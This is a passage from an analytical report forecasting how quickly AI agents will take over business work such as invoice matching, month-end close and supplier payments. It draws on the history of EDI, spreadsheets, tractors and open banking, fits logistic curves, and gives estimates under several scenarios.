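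Copying has a similar limit. A firm could start a thousand copies of a good agent in an afternoon, far faster than it could onboard a thousand people, so ordinary hiring is little guide to what would happen. But it would still have to decide which systems the agents could change and who would deal with the cases they couldn't finish. Copies also share their mistakes. If a clerk in one branch thinks a box of ten hoses counts as "each", the error stays in that branch, whereas a copied agent could make it in every branch on the same day.

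An agent's ability to read files quickly helps when the files are correct. It helps less when a purchasing limit has changed and clerks hear about the new one from colleagues without anyone writing it down. The agent could ask, as a good new employee would, but it would first have to suspect that the written limit was out of date.

Even with these qualifications, the argument holds for at least some jobs. Firms can treat an agent as a new employee in those jobs, which they could never do with EDI, so they should adopt agents there faster than they adopted most earlier business software. That doesn't mean agents will spread as soon as they are capable of the work.

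### The case for delay

The main opposing view comes from two computer scientists at Princeton, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, compare AI with electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform the economy, but over decades. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. New AI methods change the economy only after companies turn them into products, people and firms decide to use those products, and organisations, laws and norms adapt.
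2. Each of these stages has its own speed limit.
3. Better models do little to raise the limits on the later stages, which depend on people and institutions.
4. AI will therefore transform the economy slowly, even if the models improve quickly.

(They use "diffusion" for the last stage, when organisations and laws adapt, which is narrower than its meaning elsewhere in this history.)

*Lab vs. Life*, an outside analysis of the essay, explains why the stages can't all happen at once. Each depends on progress in the one before, and developers learn from how people use their products. An AI company can't learn how agents fail in a busy accounts department until some departments use them.

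Whether better models help much with the later stages is disputed. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor firmly state that "diffusion barriers won't be overcome through capability improvement". They add that AI often speeds up steps that weren't delaying the process, because earlier software had already made those steps fast. At the car plant, for example, the agent finds the missing hoses quickly and then waits days for approval.

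Taken literally, though, the claim is too strong. Better models reduced two barriers to adoption, the need for invoice templates and the cost of repairing RPA scripts, without any change in institutions.

Narayanan and Kapoor's own evidence can also be read as showing that a product change can speed adoption even when users don't change their habits. They report that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on a given day. They take this as a sign of how slowly people change their habits. But they also say that use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically, so that users no longer had to.

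Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, report that about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. This gap is a good reason not to judge adoption by counting users. However, the figures date from before most firms had tried agents, and hours of use will become a poor measure if agents succeed. An agent that pays an invoice unattended takes up none of a clerk's time, so recorded hours would fall as agents improved.

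*AI is Not Normal Technology* agrees with the two authors that organisations slow AI down, particularly where safety is at stake. But it objects to using this to play down AI's effects, because a technology could spread slowly and still be unlike anything before it. In *AI is not a normal technology*, theahura (2026) thinks the dispute comes down to whether AI will eventually do everything a person can do, only better. If it will, theahura argues, there will be no jobs left for people, and arguing about adoption is a distraction.

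That argument relies too much on definition. An agent might know American tax law better than any accountant and still be unable to sign a return as the paid preparer. Greater ability would strengthen the case for changing the rule, but someone would still have to change it. theahura's point is stronger over the long term, because a rule meant to protect customers from unreliable work becomes harder to defend when agents do the work better than the people the rule allows to do it.

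Kapoor and Narayanan have since given more attention to how institutions might speed up. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still expect human and organisational change to set the pace more than capabilities do, but they think bottlenecks call for further inquiry. If clinical trials would delay drugs that AI discovers, for instance, they want to know whether testing could be faster. They also criticise people who defend existing institutions for their own sake, and give bans on AI legal advice as an example.

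Kapoor and colleagues agree with Patel more than one would expect from the labels. They see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks whose results are easy to verify and how well it does on open-ended ones. In their own tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading agents produced. If AI lacks capability on open-ended tasks, that would help explain why agents are further along in programming than in management reporting, without any reference to slow institutions.

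### Finland and Poland have the same models

Finnish firms were more than four times as likely as Polish ones to use AI in 2025, although a firm in Warsaw could buy nearly all the same AI tools as a firm in Helsinki. This suggests that missing capability isn't the only reason for slow adoption, since firms with access to the same models would otherwise adopt AI at similar rates. Some of the gap could come from differences in firm size or type of work, and models may handle some languages better than others, but these differences probably don't explain the whole gap.

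But the comparison covers all AI, including simple chatbots, so it doesn't show that Polish firms would also be four times slower to use an agent that could do a clerk's whole job. Patel could reply that countries differ most when a technology is only moderately useful, because enthusiasts adopt it while everyone else waits. Mobile phone use, for example, differed widely between countries at first, but the gaps later closed.

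A better test would compare the same firm before and after it switched to a stronger model, with everything else unchanged. If the share of accounts work the agent completed unattended rose from 40% to 70%, capability had been the problem. If the agent produced far more correct work but managers went on approving every invoice, that share would hardly move. Few firms publish anything close to such a comparison.

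Narayanan and Kapoor's view is harder to test, because news about models can't count for or against it. According to the guide, neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change how sympathetic anyone is to their position. That is consistent with their prediction, which concerns the later stages. They concede that they could be wrong, most likely if AI learns to improve itself, and that they would then probably be completely wrong rather than slightly wrong.

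### Three slow technologies and a fast one

EDI, e-invoicing and open banking all spread slowly, so they can help explain delays but can't show how often new business technology is slow to spread. All three also usually require both sides of an exchange to adopt them, whereas many of the tasks firms want agents to do require only one side to adopt.

The spreadsheet is a natural comparison. VisiCalc, the first popular one, went on sale for the Apple II computer in 1979. A manager could change one price in a budget and immediately see every total that depended on it change, which had previously taken hours with a calculator and an eraser. VisiCalc sold about 700,000 copies in six years. A more powerful rival, Lotus 1-2-3, appeared in January 1983 and brought in $53 million that year. That would be 107,000 copies at the list price of $495, but actual sales were probably higher because dealers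 paid less than list price.

X12 is usually dated to the same year as VisiCalc, and it had 37,000 American users in 1992. VisiCalc's sales are counted in copies rather than firms, and some people bought it for use at home. But even if businesses bought only half the copies, and each bought ten, VisiCalc had reached 35,000 businesses by the mid-1980s, in about half the time X12 took to reach a similar number.

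The spreadsheet spread quickly because it had advantages that EDI lacked. One person could buy it from a department's budget, often without asking the computing staff, and it was useful on the first day even if nobody else had it. The main obstacle was the lack of computers. Only about a quarter of American workers used one at their job in 1984, so using a spreadsheet often required buying a machine that cost many times as much as the program. Agents don't face this obstacle, because nearly every office already has the computers and internet connection they need.

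Narayanan and Kapoor draw a similar distinction in their guide when they criticise a popular chart of how fast ChatGPT reached 100 million users. The chart compares ChatGPT with social networks, which depend on network effects and usually grow more slowly than apps that are useful from day one. They add that early growth mostly reflects curiosity. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but a year later it had apparently grown only to 200 million.

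The spreadsheet is a hand-picked case too, and other one-sided technologies were slow. By 1920 only 4% of American farms had a tractor, according to *Machina Economica III*, a newsletter essay on the spread of technology. A farmer didn't need a neighbour's consent to buy one. Adding some of the cases from earlier sections gives a less tidy picture:

| | Spread quickly | Spread slowly |
|---|---|---|
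| One-sided | Spreadsheets | Tractors; electric motors in factories |
| Two-sided | Pix in Brazil; e-invoices in Italy after the 2019 mandate | EDI; e-invoices in Poland before its mandate |

In both of the fast two-sided cases, a government made someone take part. The one-sided cases needed no government, but some still spread slowly. The spreadsheet caught on faster than the electric motor because it required fewer other changes. A manager could use a spreadsheet in the same office with the same colleagues, while a factory had to rearrange its machines to get the most from electric motors.

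The slow spread of tractors fits Patel's argument. Early models could plough, but most were no good for weeding between rows of growing crops, so a farm that bought one still had to keep horses and feed them all year. The Farmall, which went on sale in 1924, could do both jobs. Farmers who had waited may have done so not out of stubbornness but because earlier tractors couldn't replace their horses.

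An agent that drafts a reply or summarises a contract is a lot like a spreadsheet, because one employee can start using it today and throw away a bad result. Auditors have found mistakes in most of the large business spreadsheets they have examined, yet firms kept using spreadsheets. Firms may likewise adopt agents before they are nearly perfect.

An agent that posts entries and pays suppliers unattended is less like a spreadsheet, because it acts before anyone checks the result. The firm therefore has to give it access to its systems and decide who answers for its mistakes. Someone who built a budget in VisiCalc usually looked at it before acting on it and had to defend it in a meeting. The agent may also be like the early tractor in doing only part of the job. If it handles 80% of invoices, the firm still needs people for the other 20%, though fewer than before.

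Calling AI "normal" doesn't help much in predicting how fast it will spread. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, a historian's remarks to a conference (How to Think About Technology, 2026), describes people as adopting generative AI in "the most normal way imaginable". That could well be true, but the spreadsheet and EDI were both normal technologies, and they spread at different speeds.

### New firms in place of slow ones

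New firms might adopt agents quickly even if existing firms are slow, because a firm that starts with agents has no old approval rules to change and no clerks to reassign. If it can do the same work much more cheaply, it could take customers from firms that fail to change, and agents would spread even if few managers changed their minds.

This depends on how much of a firm's cost is office work. Suppose the car plant sells about 67,000 cars a year at $30,000 each, for sales of $2 billion, and handles 100,000 invoices. Cutting the cost of an invoice from $6 to $1.30 would save it $470,000 a year, or about $7 a car. No new carmaker will drive it out of business with a $7 advantage, so a plant that makes good cars can survive for decades with a slow accounts department.

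A bookkeeping firm is much more exposed. If wages are 60% of its costs and agents halve that wage bill, a new competitor could charge $350 a month for work that now costs $500. But customers would still have to switch. If a tenth of small businesses changed bookkeeper each year and all of them chose new firms built around agents, those firms would have 41% of the market after five years. Established firms could use those five years to buy agents from the same suppliers.

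Licences limit entry most in the professions and in banking. Revolut, a British financial app with millions of customers, applied for a British banking licence in 2021 and received one, with restrictions, only in 2024. Auditors need a licence, though bookkeepers usually don't. Where a licence is necessary, a new firm can sometimes get one by putting people in charge of the agents. In 2025 the regulator of solicitors in England and Wales quickly authorised Garfield.Law, a firm built around an AI system that helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. Named solicitors are responsible for the system's work, the client approves each step, and the system isn't allowed to propose case law.

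Agents reduce the capital a new firm needs, because it can start without hiring many people, but they don't reduce the reserves a bank or insurer must hold. Investors also have to be patient. The Diff, a finance newsletter, argues that a fast-growing industry needs everything around it re-engineered at an upfront cost, and that people's and capital markets' willingness to bear this temporary cost limits how fast the industry can grow.

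Customers' trust may be harder to win. Bench, a North American bookkeeping company that combined software with human bookkeepers, shut down without warning in December 2024, and thousands of small businesses lost access to their accounts until a buyer appeared days later. A customer who remembers that might pay an extra $150 a month for a firm that has been around for thirty years. Some investors avoid the problem by buying firms that customers already trust. Crete Professionals Alliance, backed by the investment firm Thrive, has been acquiring American accounting firms and giving them AI tools. It gets their licences and clients, but it also has to change their old ways of working.

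The clearest sign of displacement in 2026 is that some organisations in McKinsey's survey chose to build software with coding agents instead of buying it. These customers replaced the supplier themselves, with no new firm involved. Software is the field where agents are most capable, and it requires no licence and lets buyers test the result before relying on it.

A new firm can also bring agents to the car plant without competing with it. The plant could pay the firm to handle its invoices and let it use whatever agents it liked. Companies have outsourced this kind of work for decades, so the plant's lawyers would know what to put in the contract. Unlike an agent, the firm can sign that contract, carry insurance and be sued. It would charge for taking on that risk, and the plant would still have to decide who may approve a $125 correction.

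## How long it may take, by kind of work

Most technologies spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the last users join, so a graph of their adoption over time is an S-shaped curve. According to *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, the economist Zvi Griliches drew such curves in 1957 for hybrid corn seed in the American Midwest. The steepness of the curve gives a growth rate, which we can use to compare EDI with open banking, or to see how fast agents would have to spread for a forecast to come true.

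### The curve and its growth rate

The usual formula is the logistic curve:

*y* = *C* ÷ (1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *t*₀)))

Here *y* is the share of users or transactions at time *t*, *C* is the ceiling where growth stops, *t*₀ is when the share reaches half the ceiling, and *k* is the growth rate. While a technology is still rare, a *k* of 0.3 means its share grows by about 35% a year. Growth slows later because fewer people are left to join.

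The easiest way to find *k* is to use the odds, which are the share that has adopted divided by the share that hasn't. If the ceiling is 100%, the natural logarithm of the odds rises by *k* every year. The odds are 1 to 9 at 10% adoption and 1 to 1 at 50%, so they rise ninefold between the two. The natural logarithm of 9 is about 2.2, so going from 10% to 50% takes about 2.2/*k* years.

American manufacturers' electronic orders fit this almost exactly. They made up 18.4% of shipments in 2000 and 67.3% in 2018, so the odds rose from 0.23 to 2.06, about ninefold in 18 years. That makes *k* about 0.12. A technology spreading at this rate takes 18 years to go from 10% to 50%.

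Two data points can't show that growth followed an S-curve, because some S-curve will always fit them. Fink and colleagues also cite research finding that the curve describes the share of adopters much better than it describes how heavily each adopter uses the technology. Unattended completion depends on both, so past growth rates are only a rough guide to it.

### Six growth rates

British open banking has grown faster than electronic ordering did. It had 5 million active users in January 2022, according to FF News' *Open Banking passes the 5 million users milestone*, and 16.56 million connections in November 2025. If users and connections are comparable counts, the total doubled about every 2.2 years.

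By 2022 the service was adding users faster than before, but its percentage growth had slowed. It had taken ten months to go from 1 million to 2 million users and only four to go from 4 million to 5 million, which the 2022 announcement described as "accelerated speed of growth". But the number of users doubled in ten months in 2020, and at the later percentage rate doubling would have taken about a year. An S-shaped curve would produce the same pattern.

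Open banking has no obvious ceiling, because one person can have several connections. If the ceiling is 55 million connections, about one for each British adult, *k* is 0.38 and the rise from 10% to 50% of the ceiling takes 5.8 years. A ceiling of 30 million gives 4.6 years, and one of 100 million gives 6.3. These times are fairly close, but half the ceiling is 15 million connections at the lowest estimate and 50 million at the highest.

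A mandate can greatly speed up the spread of e-invoicing. In Lithuania, which had no general mandate for invoices between businesses, the share of firms sending structured e-invoices rose from 18.1% in 2013 to 26.7% in 2019, according to Statistics Lithuania's *Digital Economy and Society in Lithuania* (2023). In Italy, which introduced a mandate, the share rose from 41.6% to 94.9% in two years.

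Gondauri and Batiashvili report that the share of firms using AI rose from 7.7% in 2021 to 20% in 2025 in the EU, and from 8.7% in 2023 to 20.2% in 2025 across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

| What spread | Period | *k* | Years from 10% to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-invoices, Lithuanian firms | 2013–2019 | 0.08 | 26 |
| Electronic orders, American manufacturing | 2000–2018 | 0.12 | 18 |
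| Any use of AI, EU firms | 2021–2025 | 0.27 | 8.0 |
| Open banking connections, Britain (ceiling of 55 million) | 2022–2025 | 0.38 | 5.8 |
| Any use of AI, OECD firms | 2023–2025 | 0.49 | 4.5 |
| E-invoices, Italian firms under the mandate | 2018–2020 | 1.63 | 1.3 |

The Italian rate measures a jump forced by a deadline, and growth fell to about 0.25 once nearly every firm had joined. The AI rates count a firm as an adopter even if it uses a chatbot only once every two weeks, so they probably overstate how fast firms hand over whole tasks to AI.

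A ceiling well below 100% matters most for estimates of when a technology will reach 50%. If agents can never finish more than 45% of a firm's invoices, they will never reach half, however fast they spread. Business software suggests that ceilings vary with firm size. In 2025, 89% of large EU firms used enterprise resource planning (ERP) software, which combines accounts, stock and orders in one system, but only 41% of small firms did (*Large firms dominate EU e-business adoption, leaving small ones far behind*, The Brussels Times). ERP software has been sold for decades, so many small firms may never buy it. The ceiling should be higher for the share of transactions than for the share of firms, because large firms handle so many transactions.

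### Have adoption lags shortened?

People often say that technologies spread faster now than they used to. The best-known evidence is *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2008), which covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 47 years after its invention (45 in the version published in 2010), and they adopted newer technologies sooner.

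Fink and colleagues extended this work to 31 technologies in 139 countries. They found an average lag of 51 years for the telephone, 14 for personal computers, 6 for the internet and 2 for 4G mobile networks. In advanced economies, the lag was about 0.7% shorter for each year later that a technology was invented, so it roughly halved over a century.

Some of this fall comes from limits in the data. 4G dates from 2009 and the figures end in 2023, so no country could show a lag of 50 years. The 4G figures also count everyone who lives within reach of a network, whether or not they use it. The estimate for advanced economies since 1990 rests on only 12 observations.

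An adoption lag measures how long a technology takes to arrive in a country, not how long it then takes to spread. AI agents have almost no adoption lag, because a firm in Warsaw could buy most of them on the day they went on sale. For EDI, most of the delay came after it was available, in the decades it took to spread.

Fink and colleagues also report no trend over two centuries in how intensively advanced economies use technologies. But they measure intensity relative to the average for advanced economies, which removes any trend in the group as a whole. Their finding therefore can't show whether deep use comes faster than before.

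### How earlier forecasts turned out

In *Reaping the benefits of electronic invoicing for Europe* (2010), the European Commission said it wanted e-invoicing to become the predominant method of invoicing by 2020. E-invoices made up an estimated 5% of invoices between businesses in 2009. Reaching half by 2020 required a growth rate *k* of 0.27, more than twice that of electronic ordering in American factories.

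Paul Rohan of the Irish bank AIB expected the EU to succeed. In *The importance of setting standards*, he argued that e-invoicing would follow the path of SEPA, the EU's project for standard euro payments. SEPA was a good precedent, but he perhaps drew the wrong lesson from it, because it became universal only after an EU regulation set an end date for the old payment formats.

How far the aim was missed depends on which figures are used. Together, the 5% in 2009 and Billentis's recent figure of 64% for Europe imply that e-invoices passed half in about 2022 or 2023, which would be only two or three years late, with help from Italy's mandate. But in Lithuania only 29.2% of firms sent structured e-invoices in 2022, and in June 2026 the Commission was still holding a public consultation on how to increase adoption.

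Forecasts for open banking were much further off. In 2018 the accounting firm PwC expected 64% of British adults to be using it by 2022. At the start of 2023 there were 7 million connections, enough for only about 13% of adults if nobody had more than one. Connections reach 64% in about 2029 on the curve with a ceiling of 55 million.

A forecast can correctly predict that most firms will try a technology but be wrong about how much work they will use it for, as happened with RPA. Deloitte wrote in 2017 that RPA would reach "near-universal adoption" within five years if it kept growing at the same pace. Most large companies did try it, but in Deloitte's 2020 survey only about 13% had more than 50 automations running, up from 3%.

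AI forecasts have a mixed record. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had graded five predictions by September and marked four as missed, including one that agents would join the workforce in 2025. The website picks the "loudest" predictions, which are probably less accurate than average, and "join the workforce" is vague enough that another judge might have graded that prediction more leniently.

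A forecast about coding agents looks more accurate. Gartner predicted that they would produce 20% of public commits (saved changes to code) by the end of 2026. Lee (2026), in *가트너 2027 기술 트렌드 10개, 넷은 AI 에이전트 관리 기술*, compares this with a count that found signs of an agent in 19.4% of public pull requests (proposed changes) in August. Lee points out that commits and pull requests are different units, so the count doesn't yet confirm the forecast. Still, the count fits the pattern that agents spread fastest in software.

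Forecasters have also underestimated what AI can do. In spring 2026, experts on a regular forecasting panel predicted how long a software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. Their median forecast was 3.4 hours. A model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Someone who has underestimated how fast AI improves and overestimated how fast firms adopt it should expect a widening gap between what agents can do and what firms let them do.

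### Current forecasts for agents

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) also reports the same panel's forecast of AI use at work. The panel had 339 experts from industry, academia and policy, and the median expert expected generative AI to assist in 18% of American work hours in 2030. *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?* gives the panel's figures as 4% for 2025 and 8% for 2027.

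That path implies a *k* of about 0.33. If it continued, AI would assist in half of all work hours by about 2035. But an hour counts as assisted if a clerk asks a chatbot a question during it, so unattended work would presumably come later.

The panel is far more cautious about AI that could do nearly any office job. In April and May 2026, it considered AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree such AI exists before 2100 and, if so, expected it in 2050.

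Economists expect slow diffusion to limit AI's economic effects even if the technology improves quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey of 69 economists that ended in February 2026. On average, they gave a 61% chance of moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. Even "moderate" progress meant AI that can complete five-day coding tasks and manage complex business roles. Yet they expected economic growth to stay close to its historical trend, partly because earlier technologies took decades to raise productivity.

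Gartner's *AI’s Influence Runs Deeper Than You Think* makes a bolder forecast, that AI agents will act as intermediaries in 90% of buying between businesses, worth over $15 trillion, by 2028. Even if the share is already 20%, which is generous, reaching 90% by the end of 2028 would require a growth rate of about 1.8, faster than Italian e-invoicing under a legal mandate. The prediction could come true only if purchases where an agent did little more than search for suppliers count as "intermediated".

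Two other Gartner predictions are weaker evidence about completed work than they seem. The first is that there will be more than 10 billion autonomous agents by the end of 2030 (Gartner (2026)), but a firm can create many agents that do no useful work. The second is that employers will rehire 30% of the employees they replaced with AI by 2029, often at a higher cost, unless they plan better (Gartner). If that is right, falling headcount could make it look as if agents have taken over more work than they have.

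### Estimates for four kinds of work

The figures below are this report's own estimates of when agents will correctly complete half of each kind of work unattended. They cover work in the United States and Europe that needed a person at the end of 2026, so they exclude invoices that ordinary software already cleared. If a person checks a sample afterwards, the work outside that sample still counts as unattended.

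| Kind of work | Example | Share in late 2026 | Ceiling | *k* | Years to half | 80% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided and easily checked | Matching invoices with orders and deliveries | 4% | 90% | 0.55 | 6 | 3–12 |
| One-sided but regulated or hard to check | Month-end close | 1% | 80% | 0.40 | 12 | 6–24 |
| Two-sided over existing connections | Agreeing a credit between two EDI partners | 1% | 80% | 0.35 | 14 | 7–28 |
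| Two-sided, needing new rules or consent | Paying suppliers from a small firm's bank account | Under 1% | 80% | 0.35 after a 5-year wait | 19 | 8–42 |

The ranges come from doubling and halving the growth rate and, for the bank payments, also changing the wait. They are judgements about where the answer should fall four times in five, not statistical intervals.

**Matching invoices.** The remaining barriers are mostly inside the firm: access to the accounting system, old approval rules and the cost of checking. The starting share is a guess. *Finance Leaders Are Ready to Increase AI* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports that 67% of finance teams already run AI in accounts payable, but only 39% have built what they need to use it at scale, and "AI" includes much more than agents. Fewer than 10% of McKinsey's respondents were scaling agents in finance. The share of transactions is probably lower still.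 In 2009, 23% of European firms sent or received e-invoices, but only about 5% of invoices were electronic.

The growth rate is between that of AI use in OECD firms (0.49) and the latest rise in large organisations scaling agents somewhere (0.59). Finance may be moving a little faster than other work. Generative AI saved 1.5% of work hours in American business and financial occupations in early 2025 and 3.2% a year later, according to the survey in Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*. For all workers, the saving rose from 1.6% to 2.2%. But the finance figure fell slightly in the latest quarter, and smaller organisations in McKinsey's survey showed no growth in agents.

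The most important assumption is that small and medium-sized firms will soon start to follow the large ones. The starting share matters less. Adoption reaches 50% in 7.3 years if the true starting share is 2%, and in 4.6 years if it is 8%.

**Month-end close.** Someone has to judge which costs belong in which account, and mistakes may surface only months later. The best models still fully complete few of the tasks in Mercor's accounting test, so 1% may be too high. The growth rate is about midway between the EU and OECD rates for AI use. The estimate depends most on whether managers and auditors come to accept checking a sample of entries instead of reviewing every one.

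However fast agents spread, they can't work unattended where the law requires a person to act. In the United States, paid preparers have to sign each tax return they prepare, so agents can't complete half of those returns unattended until the rule changes. Well before then, professionals may accept that software can do the underlying work. In the survey experiment in *Beliefs about Bots* (2025), German tax advisers in the treated group thought it more likely that tax filing and payroll could be automated.

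**Agreeing a credit.** The car plant and its hose supplier already exchange orders by EDI, so an agent at the plant could claim $125 for the 20 missing hoses and an agent at the supplier could grant it. This requires both firms to have an agent that is authorised to make commitments for them. If firms adopted such agents independently and half of them had one, only a quarter of trading pairs would have one on each side. Reaching half the pairs would require 71% of firms to have one. On the curve for matching invoices, getting from 50% to 71% takes about two years.

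The rest of the extra time is for the two firms to agree on limits and on what each message means. British open banking is the closest precedent, because people adopted it after the banks had built the connections. EDI's rate of 0.12 also reflects the work of building connections. The crucial assumption is that partners can add agents to their existing agreements instead of negotiating new ones.

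**Paying from a small firm's account.** Agents can already do most of the work of preparing a payment. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Make Cross-Border Payments Faster* (2026) suggests that the near-term opportunity for multinational finance teams is to automate costly manual work without giving AI authority to move money. But an agent can send the payment only if the bank accepts its instruction.

The estimate assumes five years before most banks do this, then the same growth as for credits. A firm with a treasury system doesn't have to wait. Britain took about a year to get from its competition order to a working service, while the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took fourteen years to finish its rules under section 1033, which still aren't in force. These two cases set the range for the wait, so its length is the most important assumption.

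The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* also bases its timeline for AI on the history of the web and cloud computing. A firm could adopt either without asking its trading partners to do the same. That makes them reasonable models for invoice matching, but they would probably make work that needs another organisation's consent look too easy.

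### Faster AI, a new law or an accident

Suppose AI progresses much faster than most of the expert panel expects, so that by 2030 agents make fewer uncaught errors than experienced accountants. Better agents should help most with work that is hard to check, because managers would have less reason to review every entry. They would help less where a bank or trading partner has to agree. The estimates below use higher growth rates of 0.9 for invoice matching, 0.8 for the month-end close and 0.5 for the other two kinds of work.

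| Kind of work | Central estimate | Faster AI progress | Right of access within two years | Serious accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching invoices | 6 years | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Month-end close | 12 | 6 | 12 | 15 |
| Agreeing a credit | 14 | 10 | 14 | 17 |
| Paying from a small firm's account | 19 | 15 | 16 | 24 |

A law that gave agents access to business bank accounts within two years would cut three years from the wait, though it wouldn't make anyone use agents. A law requiring their use could spread them much faster, since at Italy's rate a technology goes from 1% to 50% adoption in about three years. But Italy only required firms to send invoices in a certain way, which is much easier to mandate than unattended work. Italy also had a financial incentive, because it could recover lost tax.

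The accident might be an agent, copied across hundreds of firms, that sends thousands of payments to the wrong accounts before anyone notices. In the table, adoption then stops for one year for invoice matching, three for the month-end close and for credits, and five for bank payments. These pauses are guesses. Forecasters have studied the possibility of restrictions. In May and June 2026, the expert panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* was asked for the chance that a major government would restrict the release of an AI model.

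The effects could also partly cancel out. Faster progress would make the date for the month-end close six years earlier, and an accident of this kind would then delay it by about three years.

### Signs to watch

Some signs would change one estimate without affecting the others.

| Kind of work | Signs that it will be sooner | Signs that it will be later |
|---|---|---|
| Matching invoices | Small firms start scaling agents; accounting software includes them at no extra charge | Growth stays confined to large firms; firms go back to approving every invoice |
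| Month-end close | Auditors accept sample checks; agents fully complete most test tasks on the first try | Regulators require a named person to review each entry; insurers exclude agents' accounting errors |
| Agreeing a credit | Standard contract terms for agents come into wide use; large buyers let suppliers' agents settle small claims | Courts let firms escape credits that their agents granted |
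| Paying from a small firm's account | Several large banks accept agents on business accounts; Congress passes a right of access that covers firms | More banks block agents; the new American data rule is delayed again |

General figures on AI use will be less helpful. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) finds that at least a fifth of workers use AI for more than 40% of job tasks, but at least half do so for less than 3%. A rise in the 3% figure would show deeper use, but not whether people still handle every transaction.

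The best sign would come from a regular survey of invoices that used to need a person, measuring the share that agents now finish correctly without one. The central estimate is about 11% at the end of 2028 and 27% at the end of 2030. If the share is already 20% at the end of 2028, the same curve would reach 50% in mid-2030. If it is only 6% at that point, the curve would not reach 50% until about 2042.
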